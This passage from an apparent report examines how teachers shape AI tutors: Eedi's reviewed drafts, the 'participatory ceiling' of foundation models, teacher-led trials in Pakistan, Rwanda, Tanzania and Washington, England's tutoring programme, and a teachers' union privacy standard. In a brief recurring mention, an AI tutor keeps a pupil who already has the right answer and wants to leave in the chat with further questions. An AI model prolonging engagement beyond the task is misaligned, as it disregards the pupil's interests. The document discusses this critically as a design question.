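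At Eedi, the tutors took "ultimate responsibility" for every message, which was reasonable because they could rewrite any message before it went out. Holding a teacher responsible would be much less reasonable if 30 pupils used an AI tutor at home and the teacher got a summary the next morning. If the AI had taught all 30 the wrong method, parents would complain to the teacher, but only the company could edit its instructions. The EU's AI Act may require human oversight when AI marks or assesses pupils. If a school complies by naming a teacher who has neither the time to check the AI nor control over it, that teacher would be in the position Elish describes.

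### What review is good for

Green's and Elish's arguments are strongest against using review as a guarantee. Review is still useful. Eedi's tutors stopped five errors, and Walkington's teachers removed half coins and curtain rods, which no automatic check covered.

Tutors can also learn from reviewing AI output. Three of the five tutors whom Google and Eedi interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts. One, who was used to identifying a pupil's misconception directly, now saw the value of asking what had led the pupil to it. Another compared reviewing the drafts to watching a colleague teach. The tutors' comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. In the German study, one tutor used the assistant's conversations to reflect on their own way of helping students.

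Faas and colleagues point out that reviewers need some judgement independent of the system, and that learning from the system gradually weakens it. One Eedi tutor admitted to being disappointed when a session came without suggestions. A tutor who has adopted LearnLM's way of questioning may teach better but be slower to notice when LearnLM generates one question too many. Schools could reduce this risk by having reviewers teach without the tool for part of the week, as Eedi's tutors did during the trial.

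The most valuable product of review may be the record it leaves. Eedi's 926 edits, each paired with the original draft, show where experienced teachers thought the model went wrong, and 410 of them concern the same fault. Someone with access to the model's instructions could use the edits to rewrite them in an afternoon. A developer could also train the model on the pairs, but companies have made this harder in schools, for good reasons. Mennuti promises that data from Google's education service will never train Google's AI models, which protects pupils but also prevents teachers' corrections from improving the models through training. Schools or companies would instead have to collect the corrections and change the instructions.

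Green's demand for evidence would also be fairly easy to meet. An education authority choosing a tutor could add known faults to a sample of drafts, such as a wrong mark, the wrong subtraction method or a needless extra question, and count how many the reviewing teachers catch at their normal workload. The test would have to use simulated pupils so that missed faults didn't reach real ones. The authority could reasonably rely on teachers who caught nine in ten faults, but a result of three in ten would show, before it signed a contract, that their checks gave pupils little protection.

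## Tools designed with teachers on top of a general model

Some teachers have helped design AI tutors, rather than only correcting the output of tutors that other people designed. They usually work with a company or university that builds on a foundation model neither of them controls. The reasons people outside the AI companies have so little influence over the model itself help explain what these projects can achieve.

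### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues collected examples of AI companies consulting outsiders about their models, and compared each one with the four modes of participation. Some companies did more than collect ratings. For Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults voted on rules for a model's behaviour or proposed their own. Anthropic kept the rules that drew wide agreement and used them in training. OpenAI recruited outside experts for red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In both cases the company decided what to do with the contributions.

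Collecting only the views that teachers agree on would be a bad approach. It would keep "Explain things clearly" but probably exclude a rule about whether a pupil with the right answer may move on, since good teachers disagree about it.

Suresh and colleagues concluded that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far the people a foundation model affects can shape it directly. One cause is that a few large companies own the leading models and answer to their shareholders. These companies have also stressed that they are not liable for what customers do with a model, so harm in a classroom has few consequences for them. Working openly with teachers' groups might be riskier for them, because a partner can criticise the company in public or attract regulators.

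The other cause would remain even if a university or a government owned the model. A foundation model is supposed to suit everyone, but people judge best what is close to their own lives. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who has to decide whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. That teacher could contribute far more to a discussion of a particular tutoring tool in their own class.

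*Teacher Perspectives on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), an American study of 13 school teachers, provides evidence for this second cause. The teachers at first named personalised feedback as a main benefit of AI, but privacy became a foremost concern after the researchers showed them particular uses, such as software that analyses pupils' reports of their own emotions. The group was small, but a questionnaire about AI in general would have recorded only the teachers' initial view of its benefits.

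### Whether Gemini is a counterexample

Google now mixes teaching data into Gemini's post-training. This refutes one possible version of the ceiling argument, that material from a single field cannot go into a general model without spoiling it for other uses. But Suresh and colleagues' claim is about who decides. Teachers collaborated with Google on the golden conversations for LearnLM-Tutor, a separate model. For Gemini itself, the role of educators outside the company is still consultation. Google chose the rubrics and the raters' task, and there is no public sign that any of these educators could insist on a change or refuse one.

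Google's decision to train the model to follow other people's instructions even fits the second cause, because the general model could learn to follow a teaching plan but could not incorporate any one group's plan.

The ceiling Suresh and colleagues describe therefore fits Gemini well, but it isn't inevitable. A company could let a teachers' body approve the teaching part of its training data, and a ministry with millions of pupils might be a large enough customer to ask for this. If a company did so and the body had real power to refuse data, the ceiling would not apply to that model.

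### The middle layer and who would pay for it

Suresh and colleagues want to move the important decisions from the foundation model to a middle layer of shared resources for each field. Nonprofits, local governments, advocacy groups or unions would own this layer. Individual tools would be built on top of it, and the people who would use a tool would decide whether they want it.

Their three hypothetical examples come from medicine, journalism and finance. In the medical one, patient groups pool recordings of different accents, adapt one speech-recognition model to them and agree on the risks to check. Each clinic then decides, without repeating this work, whether to use a transcription tool built on that model.

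A mathematics teachers' association could do much the same for the pupil who got the right answer. It might collect transcripts of what pupils typed after answering correctly, agree on which ones showed understanding, and publish a test that any tutor has to pass. A school would add its own subtraction method and could still reject a tutor that passed.

Suresh and colleagues see several dangers in their own proposal. If an AI tutor harmed a pupil, the model's developer, the association and the school could each blame the others. A middle layer with a very wide scope would be nearly as remote as the companies. A powerful company could also use the middle layer to appear to share decisions while conceding nothing. The work would fall on people who may not have time for it.

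They name possible owners but not who would pay. Only the journalism example has a source of income, the licence fees a union negotiates for articles that AI companies train on. Teachers' recorded lessons might also be worth money, but many teachers would not want to sell them, and the recordings include pupils' voices.

So far governments, charities and research funders have paid for the nearest equivalents in education. Two British ministries jointly fund England's content store, according to *AI in education*. That pays for setting something up. Running it is another matter. Suppose 450,000 pupils, the number England hopes to reach, each had one supervised tutoring session a week for 30 weeks:

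450,000 × 30 = 13.5 million sessions

At Eedi's 2025 costs, the model would come to less than £67,500 and the whole service to about £11.6 million. Voice or a more expensive model would raise the model's share, but teachers' time is by far the larger cost in a text-based tutor. Relying on volunteers for the middle layer would hide that cost.

### Three trials with teachers in the lead

*Teachers-in-the-Lead* (Burgess, 2026) reports the results of three four-month trials in which teachers were supposed to direct the use of AI. EdTech Hub, a research partnership that works on education in poorer countries, supported the trials. All three involved tools that help teachers prepare, not tutors for pupils, so they provide more evidence about teachers' participation than about tutoring.

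In Pakistan, the education company Taleemabad sent its designers into schools for a month. They shadowed teachers and did parts of the job, including taking registers and calling parents. The company had assumed that most teachers taught one grade at a time, but found them teaching two, three or even five in the same room. It then built Lesson Genie, a chatbot that plans lessons for mixed-grade classes from the government's textbooks, and put it on WhatsApp because teachers already used it.

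Burgess can trace several features to teachers' comments. Plans come in Urdu as well as English and give a time for each activity. When teachers complained that the chatbot was using the wrong textbook pages, Taleemabad let them confirm the page with a photograph.

The benefits are less certain. Teachers said that planning had taken them about an hour, and Burgess reports that it now takes one to two minutes, but that excludes the time they spend checking and adapting the plan. Lesson Genie also produced only 514 plans for 200 teachers in about 100 days, or two to three each. The trial began with 17 teachers, so some of the 200 joined late, but a tool used that seldom can't have changed many teachers' working week.

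In Rwanda, Rising Academies worked with 13 teachers and four school leaders to adapt Tari, a WhatsApp assistant it had already launched in Sierra Leone and Liberia. Rwandan primary schools have to teach in English, which many teachers learned late. Rising Academies expected requests for lesson plans, but usage records showed teachers writing to Tari in Kinyarwanda. Staff went back to the schools to ask why and found that some teachers were privately practicing their English pronunciation before the children arrived. Rising Academies added translation, which 30% to 40% of conversations now include, and replaced Tari's American accent with a recording of one of the teachers.

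The translation feature came about after the company noticed a pattern and asked teachers in Rwanda about it. The teachers did not have to sit on a committee, and the process took little of their time, but the company decided what to look for.

The Aga Khan Foundation gave teachers the most freedom. It began its work in Tanzania without a tool, asking how AI could help teachers learn from each other at weekly meetings that many of them missed. After a three-day workshop for 28 teachers, four teams built prototypes with Lovable, a program that makes apps from written descriptions, and ran experiments in their schools for eight weeks. The teachers then changed the aim and used AI mainly to prepare lessons, mostly through ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM.

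This came closer to ownership than anything in Pakistan or Rwanda, but there were still problems teachers could not fix. The products worked badly in Swahili. Tanzanian policy requires lesson plans on paper, so teachers had to copy out the AI's plans by hand. Attendance at the weekly meetings rose by 56% in one experiment and doubled in another, but Burgess does not attribute the increases to the AI because several things had changed at once.

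EdTech Hub's *Teachers-in-the-Lead Sandboxes* began with the hypothesis that involving teachers would "unlock more learning". After four months, the trials had produced plenty of evidence about teachers' confidence and the tools' features, but none yet about what pupils had learned. No trial had a comparison group using a tool that developers had built without teachers.

### Colleague AI in Washington State

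*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI Classroom in spring 2025, in which pupils talked to the AI. Twenty-one secondary teachers took part. Four of the paper's nine authors work for the company behind the tool, and the others are at the University of Washington.

The Teaching Aide feature gave teachers the most influence. A teacher writes instructions on what the AI should discuss and how, all pupils get the same opening message, and each then has a separate conversation. Eighteen teachers set up 114 of these conversations. They could try one out as a pupil, join it live and read a summary afterwards. Conversations tended to drift unless they had an explicit end point, so teachers had a reason to specify when a pupil was done. Eedi's tutors could make that decision only one message at a time, whereas in Washington it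 applied to the whole activity the teacher had set up, but to no others.

The pilot fell somewhere between inclusion and collaboration, though Liu and colleagues call it co-design. The company already had a platform with four main features, which the pilot introduced one after another. Teachers decided whether and how to use them, and their weekly comments led to changes. For example, "AI Discussion" was renamed "Teaching Aide" after teachers kept describing it as an assistant. Teachers had some earlier influence too. On its blog, Colleague AI describes 15 mathematics educators who evaluated a prototype, and a panel of teachers who label data, report bugs and suggest features.

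In *Washington Builds Partnerships for Human-Centered AI in Public Schools*, published by the state's education office (OSPI), Min Sun, one of the University of Washington authors, argues that educators should help develop the algorithm as well as the interface. Liu and colleagues do not describe the teachers taking part in any decision about the underlying model.

A ready-made marking feature can shape the criteria teachers use. The AI could draft a rubric that the teacher could edit, then mark pupils' work against it. Most teachers who used the drafts made minor changes, and none reported major ones. Liu and colleagues interpret the edits as a sign that teachers would not accept the drafts without review. Another interpretation is that the AI chose the criteria and the teachers made small corrections. Asking some of the teachers to write a rubric before seeing the draft could show which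 interpretation is right.

Teachers judged that the Teaching Aide had helped pupils learn in 35% of cases, with mixed results in another 62%. The researchers relied on teachers' reports and usage records, and did not observe lessons or test pupils. Liu and colleagues report more than 600 pupils in the pilot, while *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) reports 878 in 39 classrooms. The 2026 paper also reports that 16 of the 21 teachers used the feature in class. Of the other five, two never finished the technical setup and three found that the feature did not fit their curriculum.

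### Four science apps on paper

Teachers who are free to specify everything may still leave out important decisions. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *From Misconceptions to Evidence*, studied four proposals from a workshop in Singapore, where science teachers imagined AI apps for problems in their own lessons. Nobody has built the apps.

| Proposed app | What the pupil does | What the teacher controls | Stated safeguard |
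|---|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | Answers three questions, gets feedback, reflects | Not stated | None |
| Particle theory | Builds an explanation through a dialogue | Not stated | Privacy |
| Chemistry before mole calculations | Takes a short test, then gets help with gaps | Which concepts the test covers | None |
| Physics in real situations | Works through scenarios and films an investigation | The grade | Human review |

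All four proposals specify the scientific difficulty, what the pupil does, and what the teacher or pupil would learn from it. The first also specifies stopping after three questions. Only two give the teacher a definite power, and only two include a safeguard. None covers both data privacy and the teacher's right to change the AI's replies.

The proposals were short, and people often leave out what they take for granted, so Kadir and colleagues are right not to conclude that the teachers were careless. A developer would still have to fill those gaps, though, and would probably do it in whatever way was easiest to build. The researchers' remedy, which they have not tested, is to have teachers answer five questions before anybody builds anything. The questions cover the problem, the pupil's activity, the evidence, the teacher's authority and the safeguard. A sixth question, about who may switch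 the app off, would have been useful.

### England's tutoring programme

Aila, Oak's lesson assistant, is a recent example from England of choosing the problem before asking teachers. Experienced teachers in its trial often preferred adapting their existing plans to writing new ones with it. Fewer than one in five teachers surveyed afterwards felt it had meaningfully influenced their teaching, according to EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*.

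*AI tutoring tools to be trialled in secondary schools*, published by Government Technology in early 2026, reported that the government planned "teacher-led co-creation" of AI tutors with companies from the summer term. The tools would reach schools by the end of 2027 and could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. In *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each, or up to £2.4 million in all. It had already funded feedback tools, with £1 million for 16 companies in *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity*. From October 2025 it provided up to £1 million more for as many as ten prototypes, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site.

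In June, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) named six winners, including Eedi and Pearson. A government web page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, later counted eight. Each company works with partner schools, with an emphasis on connecting the tutor to what the class is learning. The page listed the work as still in "discovery", so it is too early in late 2026 to know how much the schools have changed.

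*AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a set of notices from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes who will own the results under the contracts. Teachers will contribute to the quality standard and the prototypes but will not own either. The government will own the standard and the information that participants, including schools, share with the companies, and it will publish the insights through the content store. Each company will keep the rights in its prototype.

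Alongside the tutors, the government is building benchmarks, and teachers are helping to write the example conversations and the criteria for scoring them. Models will have to meet a minimum standard before trials in schools. If the final version keeps the teachers' criteria, this work could be the most influential part of the programme, because every company would have to satisfy them. At this stage the benchmarks are not meant to help schools choose a product.

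Together, the content store, the digital curriculum, the standard and the benchmarks look a lot like the middle layer that Suresh and colleagues describe, except that a national government owns them. Suresh and colleagues had in mind bodies close to the people affected. A national government also has its own timetable and promises to keep, as South Korea's did with its AI textbooks.

The education researcher Ben Williamson, quoted in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026), argues that moving from prototype to pilot to national standard ignores the possibility that AI is "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". Teachers in the partner schools can influence how the tutor works, but whether England should have one was settled before they became involved.

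Human tutors also felt left out. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (2026) reported that in June they asked the government to engage with them before the rollout and worried that the tools would lack human oversight. The evidence for the programme is also disputed. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported on 1 December that one AI tool had struggled to give pupils good feedback in mathematics, and that the researchers considered the evidence for AI tutors "lacking".

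### Who made which decisions

The table shows who had the most influence over each decision. "Shared" means that teachers' requests or work changed the outcome, but someone else made the final decision. These are judgements based on the published accounts, and England's row describes the plan.

| Project | Problem | Interface | Teaching rules | Content and data | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
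| Lesson Genie, Pakistan | Shared | Shared | Shared | Government textbooks | Company |
| Tari, Rwanda | Shared | Shared | Company | National curriculum | Company |
| Teachers' experiments, Tanzania | Teachers | Teachers | Teachers | Teachers | Teachers chose among finished products |
| Colleague AI, United States | Company and researchers | Shared | Teachers, for their own classes | Shared | Company |
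| Science apps, Singapore | Teachers | Teachers | Teachers, in part | Teachers, in part | Undecided |
| AI tutors, England | Government | Shared | Shared | Government | Companies |

The last column supports Suresh and colleagues. In every project that built something, teachers used an existing model without changing it. The Tanzanian teachers had the most choice because they could switch products, which is the kind of influence customers have.

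Individual teachers could usually decline to take part, as three did in Washington, where pupils could also opt out without penalty. But none of the published accounts describes a point at which teachers as a group could have ended the project. The Tanzanian teams came closest, since they were free to abandon the purpose they had been given.

### How often this happens

Projects like these are unusual, at least in research. Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives Of EdTech*, reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education, the field that produces much of the work on AI tutors and automatic marking. Teachers came up in 97 of the papers and took part in 26, about one in eight of the total. They mostly took part by labelling data or evaluating results, with no say in the design. Learners came up in 170 papers and took part in 38, usually as test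 subjects, and parents came up in two.

Many of the papers mention teachers only to explain why the research is needed, typically in an introduction that describes marking as slow and costly. Automatic scoring of essays and short answers was the most common topic, with 56 papers, and Gaudeau and colleagues point out that it has direct commercial value to testing organisations. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs exams, supports three of the review's authors.

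Only 9.8% of the papers reported giving a system to real users. This limits the harm of leaving teachers out, since most of the systems never reached a classroom, but it also means that researchers seldom find out what they could have learned from classroom use. The review's best example of involving teachers is a set of pictures for mathematics word problems. Its creators interviewed primary teachers and used their answers to define a useful picture, so anyone who tests a model on the set applies a standard based on what teachers said.

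The sample excludes education technology journals and conferences, where co-design may be more common. Judging how deeply somebody took part is also subjective, and the reviewers agreed only moderately in these judgments.

Surveys fill little of the gap, because they mostly cover how teachers use AI and seldom whether anyone consulted them about it. EdTech Hub's 2025 survey, which Burgess summarises, covered more than 800 teachers in 29 low- and middle-income countries. Of these, 82% already used AI, although only 45% had reliable electricity, internet and devices at school. The teachers wanted professional development, formal guidance and protection for pupils' own thinking. The survey did not cover who had chosen the tools.

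### Time and numbers

Co-design takes time that most teachers don't have. The Washington teachers were asked for five to ten paid hours a week, or 35 to 70 hours each over the pilot. Four more had signed up but withdrew at the start for lack of time, and several who stayed ran out of time to write feedback as the school year ended. The teachers who remain are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, or have lighter timetables.

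Paying teachers helps, and so does moving the work to the developers, as Taleemabad did when its staff spent a month in schools. A middle layer would also help, because one group could do the work once for thousands of schools, but a few dozen people would then be deciding for all the others.

Whether a few dozen are enough depends on what the developer wants to find out. If a share p of all teachers would run into a certain problem, the chance that a random group of n teachers includes at least one of them is:

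1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 13 teachers, as in Rwanda, the chance that at least one is affected by a problem is about 95% if it affects one teacher in five, and 49% if it affects one in twenty. A small group is therefore good at finding common faults, provided that its members speak up, but bad at settling disagreements. If eight of the 13 wanted the tutor to ask another question and five wanted the pupil to move on, the share of all teachers who wanted another question could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%. Real groups are also not random samples. The Tanzanian teachers, for example, had volunteered and already had experience of design projects. Developers can fairly use such groups to find out what is wrong with a tool, but they would need a proper survey or a vote to choose a rule for a whole country.

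### Models that change underneath the tool

A tool built on somebody else's model can change when that model does. Burgess worries mainly about money, since AI costs more the more people use it and a provider can raise its prices suddenly. A new model can also change how the tool behaves, as Google found when it rebuilt its first tutor on a newer general model. Teachers' instructions are easier to carry over because they are ordinary text, but a new model may follow a rule that the old one often ignored, or apply "let the pupil go" more loosely. Trials of seven weeks or four months are too short to show how often this happens.

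The best protection against model changes is to keep the tests. A group that has stored 200 conversations, with teachers' notes on what the tutor should have done in each, can rerun them whenever the model changes and see which rules have stopped working. England wants to use its benchmarks to assess new models quickly in this way. Suresh and colleagues also put adapted models in the middle layer, but these would probably need replacing soonest, while examples, criteria and tests can stay useful through several generations of models. A group can instead run an open model, as the Vietnamese project did, and decide for itself when to change it. This requires technical staff, and the model falls behind newer ones.

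### Whether teachers' choices help pupils learn

The most serious objection is that teachers may design a tool they like and pupils may learn no more from it. None of the projects above has shown that pupils learn more. There is also some evidence that experienced people misjudge what works. Eedi's team had not expected LearnLM to do better than its human tutors, according to Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned*. If LearnLM's narrow lead on the next topic was real, a tutor that teachers had designed to let pupils go sooner might have taught them less.

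The objection is weaker than it looks, because a trial can settle only some of the questions in a tutor's design. It can show better than a panel can whether asking one more question after a right answer improves next week's test score. Whether a slightly better score is worth keeping a tired 14-year-old in a chat is a matter of judgement. A trial also won't reveal that a class contains five grades, or that its teacher is practising English before class. Developers working alone tend to get such things wrong, as Taleemabad and Rising Academies both found.

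Teachers can use trials to help settle the remaining questions. A group of teachers could write two stopping rules, either of which they would be willing to defend, and the company could assign them to pupils at random and measure learning a month later. The teachers would then see the results and choose a rule, with the right to pick the one that scored slightly lower. England's programme has the companies, partner schools and planned trials to do this before its tutors reach classrooms in 2027.

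## Contracts, purchasing and law

Few teachers will ever join a design project, but unions, education authorities and governments can change the terms on which schools use AI tutors without changing the model. They can bargain with the company, add conditions to a purchase, refuse to buy, or pass a law. In the United States, where the federal government has set few rules for AI in schools, a teachers' union has gone furthest in bargaining with companies.

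### The National Academy for AI Instruction

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced the National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding it with $23 million over five years. The idea came from Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist and AFT member who was to join the Academy's board. According to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025), the Academy was modelled on the training centres that unions such as the carpenters' run with industry. It aims to train 400,000 teachers, about a tenth of those in the United States.

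The founders also promised teachers influence over the products. In the AFT's launch announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the partnership would let teachers "tell tech companies how we can create AI that better serves kids". The announcement also promised "innovation labs and feedback cycles" to refine the tools. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, went further in *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025), saying that teachers would "co-design tools". Michael Mulgrew, the president of the UFT, spoke of developing AI "for and by educators".

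Since then the Academy has mostly trained teachers. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a March session at which about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Jing Liang Guan, a science teacher, wanted an agent that would check lessons for gaps and confusing wording. Other teachers built agents that draft letters to parents and follow district and union guidelines. Teachers controlled these small tools by choosing their rules and sources, but they did not change the underlying models.

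The companies hear from teachers less formally. AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026) quotes John Holleran, who teaches at the Academy, as saying that company representatives sometimes stop by to gather feedback and answer questions. This counts as consultation on the scale of participation. There is no public example so far of a company changing how a product teaches because of something it heard there.

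The budget may explain this. If the Academy reaches its target, it will have $57.50 to spend on each teacher. That might pay for a short course, but not for the hours of paid work that teachers were asked to do in Colleague AI's pilot. The companies also have no part in writing the courses, which keeps the training from becoming a sales pitch but gives their engineers little reason to attend.

### Criticism of the funding

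Word In Black (2025) reported that the arrangement was controversial from the start. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney argue that there is no ethical way to use AI, because the models are built on plagiarised work and benefit only a handful of powerful companies. That objection would apply to the Academy regardless of who paid for it.

The AFT responds in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* that it works with the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argues that AI is already changing schools and that a union that stayed away would have no say. It also says that it endorses no company and that members are shaping the Academy's curriculum and testing the tools.

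The union's later conduct supports this answer to some extent. In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on "student-facing" AI, such as AI tutors, in elementary schools and for a new tax on big technology companies. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, notes that less than a year earlier the union had wanted a seat at the table. The three companies that sell AI are unlikely to have wanted these demands in return for their money. Weingarten also asked the government to fund AI safety research and teacher training independent of the developers, which is hard to reconcile with an academy that the developers fund. Outsiders cannot tell whether the union would have demanded more without the money.

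### What the union's standard covers

The union bargained with its funders mainly about data. The resulting *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (National Academy for AI Instruction, 2026) is a contract between the Academy and each company that signs. Weingarten said in May that the companies had been slow to accept the Academy's standards because they would have to change their products. Microsoft signed on 7 September. Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have signed.

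The contract lasts two years. It covers AI products that are made mainly for students, teachers and school administrators and used under an agreement with an educational body. It excludes general-purpose products, even those a school has licensed, so it does not protect a pupil who asks an ordinary chatbot for help at home.

Six of the ten principles concern data, security and penalties. The other four deal with human review, transparency or changes to the product, and do not affect who makes most decisions about teaching.

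| Principle | What the company must do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Human oversight | Leave room for people to review decisions; explain in plain language how the product works, what data trained the model and where it fails; let schools switch products on or off by grade, age and use | How the tutor teaches |
| 7. Transparency for families | Publish a guide and answers to common questions, after hearing the Academy's views | The final wording, and everything about the product itself |
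| 8. Equity and accessibility | Test the product with different groups of pupils, disclose gaps and plan to close them, and pay for an independent study | How to close the gaps |
| 9. Changes to the product | Give notice of material changes and let school administrators manage the settings | Which features to build, and when to replace the model |

Principle 4, the human-in-the-loop clause, prohibits AI systems from making decisions for teachers or students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". A company can comply by giving teachers a way to check, even if nobody has time to use it, and the supervised sessions at Eedi show how much time checking takes. The ban on automated grading without human review applies to teachers rather than the companies, because the contract has the Academy teach educators that they must not do it.

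One clause bars companies from offering companion-style features designed "to keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires". It is aimed at chatbots that simulate friendship. A tutor that asks another question when a pupil already has the right answer and wants to leave, as LearnLM did at Eedi, is not a companion, so nothing in the contract would stop it.

Two principles about data affect teaching indirectly by limiting what an AI tutor may remember. A school can have a product's memory switched off, and pupils must be able to see and erase what the tool has saved about them. This constrains tutors that adapt to a pupil's history, such as one in Eedi's 2026 trial. A company also needs a school's written approval to log keystrokes, monitor attention continuously or infer emotions. Microsoft negotiated an exception for two tools that coach students in public speaking.

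Only Principle 7 requires a company to hear the Academy's opinion before releasing something, in this case the guide for families. The company must meet the Academy within 90 days and consider its feedback "in good faith". Microsoft published guidance for parents and educators on 2 December, just inside the deadline. If the same procedure applied to an AI tutor's written instructions, teachers would have a formal say in how the tutor teaches.

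Principle 8 gives the Academy more power than any other principle does. Within 12 months each company must pay for a peer-reviewed study of how AI products in schools perform for different groups of pupils. Either the Academy or an independent academic institution picks the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. The company may advise but cannot edit or delay the result. Google's team, by contrast, chose the headings for its own tests. The researchers could examine whether a tutor's extra questions help fluent English speakers but hold back pupils still learning the language. They would have to use public data or properly authorised studies, because the company may not use its own records of pupils for this. Only the Academy, not schools, can enforce this duty.

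Principle 9 opens with "Educators, not vendors, decide how AI Provider Educational Products evolve in classrooms", but the terms under it are weaker. A company has to give notice before it switches on new data collection, new autonomous actions or material changes in how the AI works, and administrators can then enable or disable the feature. That helps a school whose tutor starts behaving differently after a change of model. But administrators rather than teachers control the settings, and they can only accept what the company has built or do without it.

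Within these limits, the Academy is the closest thing so far to the union-owned layer of shared rules that Suresh and colleagues proposed, though its rules cover privacy and safety but not teaching.

### Why teachers' corrections cannot reach the model

Principle 1, the strictest of the ten, bars companies from using prompts, replies, uploaded files or any other data from pupils or teachers to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The ban has no end date, and it also covers the company's partners, data collected before the contract, and data with the names removed.

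It protects teachers in two ways. A company cannot use a teacher's lesson plans to improve a model and then sell that model to schools. It also cannot pass on what pupils typed, which matters because a teacher's correction usually sits next to a pupil's words. Removing names may not be enough to protect pupils' privacy. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) gives an example in which a pupil's essay mentions a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after such a trip. A model with both texts could identify the child.

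Like Google's promise not to train on data from its education service, the clause keeps teachers' corrections from reaching the model. In an American school district with these terms, a company could not train a model on edits like those Eedi's tutors made. It also could not test its next model on them, because the clause covers benchmarking. It probably could not even have staff read the edits to improve the AI tutor's instructions for everyone, because Principle 3 rules out using such data for product development.

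As an exception for safety, a company may use the minimum necessary data to detect threats such as self-harm, grooming, bullying or security attacks, and to improve the safeguard that detects them. It has to be able to show that each use qualifies. The company could therefore use a pupil's conversation to improve a filter that detects bullying, but not to improve a tutor's ability to recognise that a pupil has understood.

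Other routes remain open, though each is narrower:

| Route | What it can change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The district exports its own conversations and corrections | The instructions the district controls, and its own tests | Other schools don't benefit unless districts share |
| Teachers write example conversations for the company outside the product | The model, through post-training | The company chooses the teachers and the task |
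| Teachers describe faults to company staff in general terms | Whatever the company decides | Depends on somebody listening |
| The company studies anonymous technical data | The product, but not the generative model | Shows what happened, seldom why |

The district's own route is the most promising for teachers. Districts own the data and can export it at any time in ordinary formats. But a district can't act on its corrections without the company's permission to edit the tutor's instructions, which the contract does not require the company to give.

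The last route is also where the ban is weakest. The contract allows companies to use "telemetry", technical data that cannot reasonably identify anyone, to improve products, but not to train generative models or build profiles. Operational records may be hard to distinguish from anonymised records of pupils' work, and the company will usually decide which is which.

Principle 1 also has no provision for consent. A district can approve written exceptions to the limits on tracking, but it cannot offer its teachers' corrections for training, even if the teachers and families agree. That is a reasonable default, because consent easily becomes a formality. A later version could allow an exception for teaching, with the Academy approving each use. The National Tutoring Observatory is collecting lessons to share openly, which suggests that some teachers and families might agree.

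### How enforceable the contracts are

Weingarten called anything less than legally enforceable terms "simply a wish list", and the agreement provides two means of enforcement. A district that adds the protections to its own contract can seek damages, and can end the contract if the company fails to fix a serious breach. The Academy can withdraw a company's right to display the Standard, but only after notice, time to fix the problem and talks between senior people. It cannot do so just because a repair is unfinished if the company is working on it diligently. It must normally give the company five business days to comment before naming it in public. Both the district and the Academy can seek an urgent court order if pupils are at risk.

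It is less clear than the announcements suggest whether schools get these rights automatically. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports Smith saying that the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, whether or not it acted. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that districts "can add them" to their agreements, and the signed text likewise refers to customers who have opted in. In a dispute, the signed text would count for more. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* (Keierleber) reports that about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest by early December.

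Anthropic's terms may reach schools more easily. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which is based on the union's press release, the Standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. However, the copy that the National Academy for AI Instruction and Anthropic signed still mentions customers who have opted in, so the automatic application may rest on a separate commitment. Claude for Teachers is for adults only, so the agreement currently protects mostly the information teachers enter about pupils and does little to protect pupils from poor AI tutoring.

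Companies can leave the Standard with 60 days' notice, but the ban on training with data already collected still applies after they leave. A district that has written the protections into its own contract should keep them for as long as that contract lasts. Districts that relied on the public announcement would have much less protection. Microsoft does not yet have the independent certificate for managing AI systems that the Standard requires, and it has until the end of 2027 to get one.

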